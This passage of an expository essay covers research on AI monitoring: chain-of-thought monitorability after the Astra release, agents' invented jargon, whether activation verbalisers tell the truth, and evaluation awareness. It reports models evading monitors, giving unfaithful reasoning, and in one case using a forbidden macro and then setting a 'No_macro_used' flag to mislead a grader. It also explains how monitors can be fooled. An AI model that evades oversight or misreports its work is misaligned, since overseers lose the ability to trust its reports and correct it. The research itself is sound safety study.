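The dispute began on 1 September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that the recurrent depth in Astra would make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique appeals mostly because it saves money. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If these savings carried over to the largest models, a company that refused the technique would pay two to ten times as much for the same performance.

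Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. He was more worried about later models than about Astra, which, as he read the article, still relied partly on written reasoning. He thought the natural next step was to add more loops until a model reasoned almost entirely in activations, which would very likely make chain-of-thought monitoring useless. Several other experts told Kahn they feared that OpenAI would make the technique normal and that competitors would take it further.

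Pachocki said within hours that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By the formula above, doubling the depth roughly halves the minimum amount of text, so a long chain of reasoning would still have to pass through a good deal of it. Some critics relented, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true and called the reply great news. A researcher who posts as xuan had argued earlier that a little looping is much like adding a few layers. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still saw a race to the bottom, and urged him to organise an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper and now at OpenAI, said he would love the leading companies to commit to never training a large recurrent model.

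Depth sets only an upper limit on what a model can do between tokens. A better-trained model can get more out of the same number of layers, and this seems to have happened. OpenAI's system card for Astra, published on 3 September, reports that chain-of-thought monitorability fell substantially, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains that often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When Astra wrote longer chains, the gap with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly closed, except in tests of destructive actions and one set of health questions. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the length of task Astra could do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold, although some test questions may have leaked into its training data.

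Astra was also better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1% in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra also evaded its monitors in some tests where OpenAI told it to.

OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause this increase in control. It found that the increase was correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability probably does not explain the whole decline in monitorability, because the fall was larger than earlier trends would predict. The essay also points out that OpenAI's explanation would be worse news, because a company can abandon an architecture or fix a mistake in training but is unlikely to give up capability.

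Pachocki wrote on 6 September that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Besides the two changes measured in the system card, he mentions that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Companies have to supervise many of these messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. OpenAI promises in the system card not to accept further losses beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it gives no figure for the limit.

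So the restraint that Greenblatt and Kokotajlo asked for looks necessary to their case but not sufficient, because Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor even though its depth stayed close to that of a model from 2023.

### Words that change their meaning

Readable reasoning can also fail more simply, when its words lose their usual meanings. *On Thinkish* quotes a passage from o3's chain of thought that includes "disclaim disclaim" and "synergy customizing illusions". People who have studied such passages take "fudge" to mean sabotage and "cunning" to mean getting round a constraint, while "overshadows" seems to change meaning with context.

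According to the essay, this vocabulary drifts because nothing keeps it stable. Human languages drift too, but speakers have to make themselves understood, which slows the change. The English word *gesælig*, roughly "blessed", took about a thousand years to become "silly". A chain of thought has no listener, and training rewards the final answer, so the model can use any wording that helps it reach that answer, including wording that no person can follow.

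Newer models are not always harder to read than older ones. According to the same essay, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were progressively more legible than o3, probably because OpenAI corrected the problem. Drift in vocabulary therefore looks more reversible than the growth in what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

When AI agents write to each other, their readers are also models. Emergence, a laboratory in New York, put ten agents into each of eight simulated worlds and observed most of them for 16 days. Seven worlds each ran on a single developer's models and the eighth on a mixture. The agents managed resources, built tools and voted on shared decisions. Robert Booth reported in the Guardian on 15 September 2026 that within days the agents were using phrases and shorthand that nobody had given them.

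One Anthropic agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers, so the paper had presumably improved over three reviews. DeepSeek agents called a program that made tools for others a "forge-smith". Agents on Mistral's models wrote "ledger remembers" about 5,000 times, as a reminder that the record of their past conduct would affect how others judged them. According to RBC-Ukraine, the researchers could not work out what a DeepSeek agent meant by "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted".

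Headlines that called this a secret language went too far. According to The Insider, which read the full study, Emergence's researchers do not treat shared jargon in itself as evidence of concealment. Tony Thorne, a slang specialist at King's College London, compared the agents' language to business jargon, which unites its users and excludes outsiders. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) rejects most of the conclusions people have drawn from the study, but agrees with Emergence's Satya Nitta that being able to observe a conversation is different from understanding it.

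It is hard to say how much of the conversation was unintelligible. The Insider gives 40% of messages in the Gemini world, 35% in OpenAI's and 30% in Claude's. These figures come from other language models, which estimated whether a technically trained outsider could recover a message's general meaning, so they don't show how often human readers failed. 24tv, citing Euronews, ranks the three worlds in the same order but gives 55%, 50% and over 40%. It adds that the Mistral agents stayed readable, despite repeating one stock phrase thousands of times. Invented phrases evidently don't hinder readers much if the context makes their meaning clear.

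Emergence studied messages between agents rather than chains of thought, but the finding matters for monitoring because, as Pachocki says, the two are increasingly mixed. *A Concrete Roadmap* suggests training a second model to translate reasoning that people can no longer follow. That might work, but someone would have to check that the translation is right, as with a verbaliser's output.

### Legible but incomplete

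Reasoning written in plain English can also leave out what matters. *On Thinkish* describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer B. The hints swayed the models, but their written reasoning gave a different justification. Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into chains of thought, and the models sometimes reached the right answer anyway, so they can't have depended on every written step. Activations can also encode beliefs that the model never writes down.

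Korbak and colleagues accept that the written reasoning is incomplete. They argue that a monitor needs only enough evidence to catch misbehaviour, and that a rise in detection from 60% to 95% is valuable even if the text omits a great deal. But when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe.

The other objection is that the benefits of readable reasoning may not outweigh its drawbacks. A model that reasons internally is faster and cheaper to run than one that writes out its steps, and users benefit from the lower price. The less readable option may sometimes be safer too. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that training directly on the reasoning could make models behave substantially better, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement. They therefore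 don't recommend preserving readable reasoning in all circumstances.

Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects self-interest to help keep reasoning readable, because nobody wants a very capable model that can cause severe harm undetected. *Astra is hard to monitor* is less hopeful, because readable reasoning benefits the public as well as the company that pays for it, so each company has a reason to preserve less of it than would be best for everyone. This supports a common standard, but outsiders would need a way to check compliance, and in the Astra dispute they had little information besides Pachocki's post. Dean Ball, who thought the alarm misplaced, wants independent experts to examine such design decisions and report to the government and the public.

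OpenAI is meanwhile looking for other methods. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. Those monitors would have to interpret the network's activations, a task that readable text was supposed to make unnecessary.

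## Are the translations true?

A monitor that describes activations in words is useful only if the descriptions are true. Anyone who reads both French and English can check a translation between them, but nobody can read activations. Researchers therefore have to decide what would make a translation of activations correct before they can test one.

### What counts as correct

Natural language autoencoders already test whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description. An older standard is whether a translation leads a listener to the same beliefs as the original message. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied AI agents that had learned to communicate by sending each other lists of numbers. Suppose one agent is driving a car, and a message it receives at a junction makes it 90% sure that the sender is coming from the north. A good English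 translation would leave a human driver about equally sure. "I'm going" would be a poor translation, even if drivers often say it, because they say it whichever way they are coming from. In the experiments, matching beliefs recovered more of the messages' content than a conventional machine-translation method, and it helped people and agents work together. However, the method could only choose from a fixed list of phrases, while a verbaliser writes its own.

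Auditors need a description to rule out false accounts, which is a stricter requirement than accurate reconstruction. If a description fits a model planning to cheat as well as one planning to ask for help, auditors can't use it to determine which the model is planning. It could still reconstruct the activation well if changing the plan it mentions barely changed the reconstructor's output.

### Themes and details

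Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents, where anyone can compare its descriptions with the text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and checked them. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned. Most false claims were, like this one, closely related to the text's subject.

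The researchers ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across several tokens were also more likely to be true. In another test, they deleted claims one at a time and passed the shortened descriptions to the reconstructor. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the results for any single text were noisy. The share of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training, even though true claims helped reconstruction more.

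Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found a worse trend. As reconstruction improved, an index of false claims and bad writing rose, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Part of the increase came from worse writing, which Anthropic had also seen, but the share of unsupported content rose too, by up to 11 percentage points. The two teams used different models and judges, so both findings may be correct for the autoencoders each team studied.

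Lek and colleagues also checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. These figures probably overstate how many claims were false, because a correct claim about a rhyme that the model is planning would also lack support in the text so far. But many of the errors are plain. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation correctly said that the text was revealing someone's real name, but offered the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

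Another language model, given only one of these same descriptions, picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. A description can therefore be useful for prediction even though most of its claims fail a fact check.

The details may be wrong because the activation doesn't contain them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims in descriptions by a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B with false alternatives. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The share of details the activation contains is probably higher, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But probes also recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time after correction for guessing, compared with about 18% for the general subject. A verbaliser whose first training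 examples often included quotations may keep producing them even when the activation contains none.

### Tests for a hidden code

False claims might also be part of a private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change should have broken a code that relied on exact wording, but the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. FVE fell much further when they shortened each description to two or three sentences, but shortening also removes information.

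*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result with a released Qwen autoencoder. A separate model rewrote each description without changing its meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstructed activation only 2.1% as far as swapping in a description of a different conversation. About one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and a reader could not have told from the text which ones. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so the autoencoder seems to rely somewhat on word order.

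Dingeto found private codes in a small artificial setting. He generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five runs of the standard training, the verbaliser learned to make false statements that the reconstructor depended on. For instance, it might write "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to treat "mirror" as a sign for the lamp. To confirm these were private conventions, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. With this second reconstructor, the share of claims in the coded parts that affected the reconstruction dropped from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

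Rewording would not expose a code like this, because a sentence about a mirror is still about a mirror after being paraphrased or translated into French. Anthropic's tests are good evidence against a code hidden in strange phrasing, but they provide little evidence about a code made of false statements in normal English.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) suggests that false statements can do this job in a real language model too. Zhang and Turner changed the summaries used in the warm start so that a Qwen verbaliser began by making implausible claims. After full training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet the autoencoder's FVE was 0.68, against 0.70 with a normal start. Because the start was deliberately bad, this result shows what the training allows rather than what it usually produces. But a language model also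 judged only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, although Denamganaï points out that nobody established how reliable this judge was.

For the released Qwen autoencoder, Dingeto blames vagueness rather than a code. Its reconstructions held up under paraphrasing but failed when he masked the content words, as expected if they depend mostly on the general subject.

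### Picking out an activation and telling the truth about it

In October 2026 Denamganaï tested directly whether a description can rule out false accounts. He took 40 real chatbot conversations and recorded one activation near the end of each. He then needed a reader to choose between competing accounts of an activation. Human readers would have been too slow, so he used the autoencoder's own reconstructor, AR, which turns each account c into an activation. An account's score is the cosine of the angle between that result and the real activation h:

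score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

The score is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction, and the account with the highest score wins.

He treated the verbaliser's own description as the true account. For each activation, he compared it with eight accounts of other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons. He then had another model replace a single claim in the description with one that had no basis in the conversation, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The true account won only 60.2% of the time against these altered versions, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Changing two or four claims made little difference.

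The geometry explains why one false claim is so hard to detect. The reconstructor already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves its output by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for small angles, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false claim therefore adds about 0.06 degrees of error. A light rewording that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much.

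This is also why training does so little to encourage true claims. It rewards "trademark" over "copyright" only as far as the word brings the reconstruction closer, and that gain is tiny. A description that confuses one conversation with another puts the reconstruction about 24 degrees further off, so training strongly rewards telling conversations apart. No part of the training sets a true account against a closely matched false one and rewards the verbaliser for making the difference clear.

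The result may still contain a weak signal. When Denamganaï swapped single words without trying to make a claim false, the original description scored higher than the altered one between 48.0% and 50.9% of the time, no better than chance. It beat the false claims slightly more often, contrary to his prediction that fluent falsehoods would be harder to reject. He also trained a small probe on the reconstructor's output, which detected another kind of altered description far better than the cosine score did (0.90 against 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). The output may therefore contain information about truth that the score does not capture, but he had not yet tried the probe on the false claims.

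This is one experiment on one autoencoder, with few conversations. Denamganaï argues that his substitute reader should, if anything, make the tool look good, because it was trained alongside the verbaliser and compares each account with the real activation, which a person never sees. A bigger problem is that he assumed, as he acknowledges, that the original accounts were true. Lek and colleagues count 92.6% of the claims from a released Qwen autoencoder as unsupported by the text. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and no reader could prefer the original for being true. Such cases would push the result towards 50%, so the 60.2% can't be taken as a clean measure of how well the method separates truth from falsehood until someone repeats the test with verified accounts.

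### Identifying without explaining

All the false claims in that test were about the conversation, which an auditor can read anyway. Claims about what the model is doing, such as that it is hiding a mistake, matter more and are much harder to check. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction is not evidence for such claims.

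They give the example of a description that lists words a state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the remark about bad news would not affect the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. The remark is supposed to explain what the state does, but the score measures only how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

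Anthropic's steering experiment with "reward" and "penalty" seems to contradict this. The edit changed Claude's answers, so the explanatory words must have had some effect on the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the resulting state, though it influences the answer, could represent the instructions rather than a belief about rewards. The evidence that this state matters also came from steering the model and observing its behaviour, which is a separate test from reconstruction.

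They are less impressed by the finding that deleting true claims does more damage than deleting false ones. Deleting a false but related claim also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how related a claim is rather than whether it is true. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test any explanation of what the model was doing.

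A verbaliser can get such an explanation right, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer. The graph supported the explanation, as a feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool ran and outweighed the one for "ends in 92". The descriptions also mentioned deception when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, but the graph could not confirm that interpretation.

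Šekrst and Geld are right that a high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, but that doesn't mean most explanations are false. Anthropic's case studies include several explanations that held up under other tests. The researchers chose which cases to present, though, so nobody knows how often such explanations are correct.

Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors edit the explanatory part of a description and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the explanation should count as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They also want published rates of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims nobody can check. Publishing these rates would be a sensible warning, but the estimate is rough because,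 as they admit, the two rates may differ.

### Proposed repairs

Several teams have tried to make descriptions more truthful by changing what the training rewards. Lek and colleagues start from the problem that the reconstruction score can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. A reconstructor that guesses "right" has a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, an average of 2. If the description correctly says "horizontal", only right and left remain, and the same guess has an error of 0 or 4. The average is still 2, so the score doesn't improve even though the description has ruled out half the possibilities.

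An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards the verbaliser when its description helps to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either right or up, the description "horizontal" is now enough to show that it is right. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
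|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for classifying the source text and had fewer writing defects, but most claims still failed the check, even in the best case. The new reward mainly prevents standard training from increasing unsupported claims. It doesn't reward truth, and Lek and colleagues say it may favour unsupported wording that helps the reconstructor.

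*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AVPO, a training method that rewards a verbaliser for agreeing with the source text. The verbaliser makes eight attempts to write out the original text from a single activation. Another model then answers questions about the text using only one attempt at a time. Training favours attempts that lead to better answers and match the source's names and numbers. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version answered 62.5% of questions about the general meaning correctly and 62.3% of questions about details. The strongest rival method, which answers questions directly from the activation, scored 45.4% and 53.1%.

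On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, rival methods invented a patient's name in 87–99% of cases, compared with 10% for AVPO. But the rate was already 6% before the preference training, so the improvement came from asking the model to rebuild the text instead of answering questions. AVPO also gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided false names by leaving names out. Preference training made some other details less accurate, with correct statements of the patient's sex falling from 96% to 70%. It also made the text repetitive. In the version with the best scores on Llama, more than a third of the outputs were mostly repeated phrases. Zhao and colleagues did not include a natural language autoencoder in the comparison.

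Dingeto changes the model under study instead of the verbaliser. In his method, RECAP, developers choose some facts in advance and train the model so that a simple probe can always read them from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalisers then almost always stated the chosen facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, 44–46% of the chosen words the verbaliser stated were true, compared with about 6% without RECAP.

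The probe was more reliable than the text. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for a probe on the ordinary model. Dingeto then simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that lowers the reconstruction score least. The probe still detected these substitutions with an AUC of 0.952, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.508, about chance. RECAP did not measurably reduce the model's ability to predict text with 64 chosen words, but the reduction was noticeable with 512. It protects only the facts that developers choose, and the benefit fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless they keep applying it. In effect, RECAP turns part of the translation problem back into measuring traits that someone has named in advance.

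Better use of the existing method may also help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the verbaliser read activations from several layers and positions at once, and introduced changes that reduce false claims. These changes also improved its results on auditing tasks, such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model. All their measures improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing results worse. Developers who train until reconstruction stops improving may therefore get a less useful auditing tool.

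### A test with planted facts

None of these repairs shows that descriptions are true when they go beyond the text, which is where it matters most. AVPO and Flow-NLA were both judged against the source text, which an auditor already has. Denamganaï points out that a monitor with access to both the text and the activations can beat a text-only monitor only on questions that the text leaves open. To test descriptions on those questions, researchers need to know something about the model's internal state that the conversation doesn't reveal, and the best way is to put that information into the model themselves.

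Denamganaï suggests steering a model along a persona direction while it processes a fixed conversation. Researchers could run the same conversation twice, steering once towards flattery and once towards frankness, and offer two accounts that differ only on this point. Someone who reads only the conversation can do no better than 50% at choosing between them, so a higher score must come from the activations. The researchers would also have to confirm that the steering worked, for example by letting the model continue the conversation and judging its answers. But steering may produce activations unlike any the verbaliser saw in training, which would make a failure hard to interpret. As alternatives, he suggests giving the model a secret instruction that the monitor doesn't see, or training a hidden goal into it, which is closest to the real danger.

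Anthropic has used a model with a planted goal in an auditing contest, but it graded the investigators' final reports and did not test whether the descriptions distinguished the true goal from close alternatives. Encouragingly, activation oracles have recovered secrets that researchers trained into models and that never appeared in the conversation. But Denamganaï cites work by Millicent Li and colleagues, who found that verbalisers' descriptions often reflect their own knowledge instead of the target's. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the target may contain the same secrets, and could then output one without reading it from the activation. A fair test would therefore also give the verbaliser activations from a version of the model without the planted fact, and check that the fact disappears from its descriptions.

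The test would need to be larger than Denamganaï's. Using about 390 conversations instead of 35 would reduce the standard error from 6.7 percentage points to about 2, which would make a true success rate of 60% easy to distinguish from guessing.

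## Do internal readings reveal what behaviour hides?

Suppose someone asks a model how a certain poison works, and it answers "I don't know". Someone reading the transcript can see that the question was about poison, but can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, because the words would be the same either way. Denamganaï argues that reading activations as well as the transcript can help a monitor only with questions like this one, which the transcript leaves open. On other questions, a monitor that reads only activations may do worse than one that reads the transcript, since an activation need not contain every detail of the text.

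Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets a stricter limit. With the weights and settings fixed, the text determines the activations, so someone with the text, the weights and unlimited computing power could work out every activation. In symbols,

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Y is the behaviour to predict, A is the activation, and O is everything the model computed A from. The formula measures how much A reveals about Y to someone who already knows O. Real readers can't compute A from O and usually don't have the weights, so a probe can still predict Y better than they can. But this may only mean that the model had already done some computation that the reader would have had to repeat, so it isn't evidence of a hidden intention.

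When the input text is enough to answer a question, activations seem to add little. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues gave a language model only the input text and asked it the questions that researchers use to test verbalisers. The model matched or beat the verbalisers on questions about features of the text.

The results on lie detection that Denamganaï reviews are discouraging, although lies ought to be a better case for internal readings. Probes distinguished honest from deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999, but the deception in those tests was visible in the transcript or the chain of thought. In a later test on seven kinds of lie, every detector did worst on lies that could not be identified from the transcript alone, which are the only ones where a probe could have an advantage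 over a perfect reader.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan created a case in which a model's usual behaviour hid a change. The experiment used two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers directly. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice, from none to all. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so the harmful answers should account for any consistent difference between copies.

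The behavioural test covered other subjects. One set had 30 questions, each in six wordings, that gave the model a chance to take more resources, access or influence than its task needed. An answer counted as aligned only if the model declined. Two further sets tested whether the model accepted being stopped or modified, and whether it refused harmful requests. Another language model classified the answers.

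Models answer differently from one run to the next, so Kaplan first measured how much the scores moved when nothing had changed. In this null test, every copy answered every question twice. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about the number expected by chance.

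This noise determines how small a drift the test can find. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level,

smallest detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

With Qwen's reasoning on, the standard error was about 1.1 points, so the smallest drift the test could detect was about 3 points. Detecting a drift half that size would take four times as many questions.

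Kaplan took the internal readings with the published code for trait-space monitoring. The table gives the reading for power-seeking, the trait closest to the self-interest questions, as a percentage of the shift between the copy trained on correct advice and the copy trained only on harmful advice. The self-interest rows give the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points.

| Qwen, by harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
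|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers stayed level up to a 75% harmful share and shifted only at 90%. A large change at 75% is unlikely, because the 90% confidence interval puts that copy within 3 points of the copy trained on correct advice. Yet the 75% copy's internal reading had already made 71% of its full shift, and so had its behaviour when Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

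In Llama, which has no reasoning to switch off, internal readings and behaviour moved together, though not at exactly the same rate. At a 75% harmful share, the power-seeking reading had made 94% of its full shift, while the self-interest score had made 61%.

A few sentences of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate run, the 75% copy drifted by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points after 256 tokens of it, even though Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before it finished. Meaningless filler of the same length, such as repeated dots, seemed to hide some of the drift too, but less. The model doesn't appear to have been hiding misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers, since only 6 of 349 replies from this copy combined the two.

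One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that the model's original safety training has more effect when the model reasons. Reasoning also moves every copy towards a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences, but Kaplan points out that this can't account for a 30-point gap. Fine-tuning on answers that include reasoning would test the first explanation.

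The internal reading indicated a problem that the standard test missed. A company that tested the 75% copy only in its default configuration would have passed it. A customer who later turned reasoning off to save money would then have got harmful answers to about four in ten medical questions.

A better behavioural test gave the same warning without access to the activations. Kaplan also took the internal readings with reasoning off, before the model had written anything, so they unsurprisingly matched its behaviour with reasoning off. They measured what the model had learned but didn't predict what it would write after thinking. Choosing what to score also mattered. In a preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour hardly moved, although self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

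The internal reading was also less specific than the behavioural one. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading without making the model's self-interest answers any less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. Without a matching copy trained on correct advice, an engineer could easily have mistaken the harmless change for a dangerous one. The internal reading was not clearly more sensitive to small amounts of harmful training data either. It reached 20% of its full shift when a quarter of the answers were harmful, but two copies trained on identical data with different random seeds differed by 16%.

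### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Switching off the reasoning exposed a model that wasn't trying to hide anything. A model that recognises tests might behave well with reasoning on or off, but differently with real users. Kaplan did not test deliberate concealment, and the experiment's questions looked like test questions to both language models that rated them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model chose not to blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing suggesting it suspected a test, but the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

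To measure this across many tests, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and ran the verbaliser on each token. Another model then judged whether each description showed awareness of being tested, and not just that the text looked like, say, a chemistry exam. Its judgements agreed with those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did.

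By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

The researchers chose 5% because the measure had flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so results just above 5% mean little, while 26% is much more convincing. The percentages also depend on the number of tokens. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the mistakes were independent, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

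1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

and with 200 tokens it would be 18%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accordingly use the measure to compare tests with each other, and don't treat 26% as the chance that the model believed it was being tested.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved when the belief should have moved. They did this in three ways:

- They compared tests with real use, and found more awareness on the tests.
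- They steered the model towards or away from the direction that separates "you are being tested" from a neutral prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose or fell as expected.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks support the measure, but they don't show that it does better than a careful reader of the prompts. Someone who saw only the prompts would also rate tests as more test-like than real conversations, and the rewritten versions as less so. Steering is a stronger test because it changes the activations directly, but it shows only that the verbaliser can detect a concept the researchers have added, which may be easier than detecting a suspicion that arose by itself.

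In the blackmail test, by contrast, the model mentioned its suspicions more often than the verbaliser detected them. Part of the problem is that a sample of fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long can easily miss the passage about being tested. But even at tokens right next to the model's own statement of suspicion, the descriptions showed no sign of it. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

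Researchers could also just ask the model whether the conversation looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the question may prompt the model to connect clues it had not connected before, and that a deceptive model could lie. They have not shown that the verbaliser works better than asking.

It is also unclear how much unspoken awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026), in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. In Kaplan's own data, Qwen mentioned being tested on 75% of questions when its prompt contained 100 harmful medical exchanges, yet its behaviour did not drift. Such awareness is a reason to distrust a good test result, but it doesn't show that the model would have behaved badly with a real user.

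Sometimes the transcript already contains the misconduct. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, then set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True". Anyone who read the script could have caught this. According to the descriptions, the model was also thinking about a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. That matters for deciding how to retrain the model, but a monitor that only had to raise an alarm could have relied on the text alone.

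### A contest to find a hidden motive

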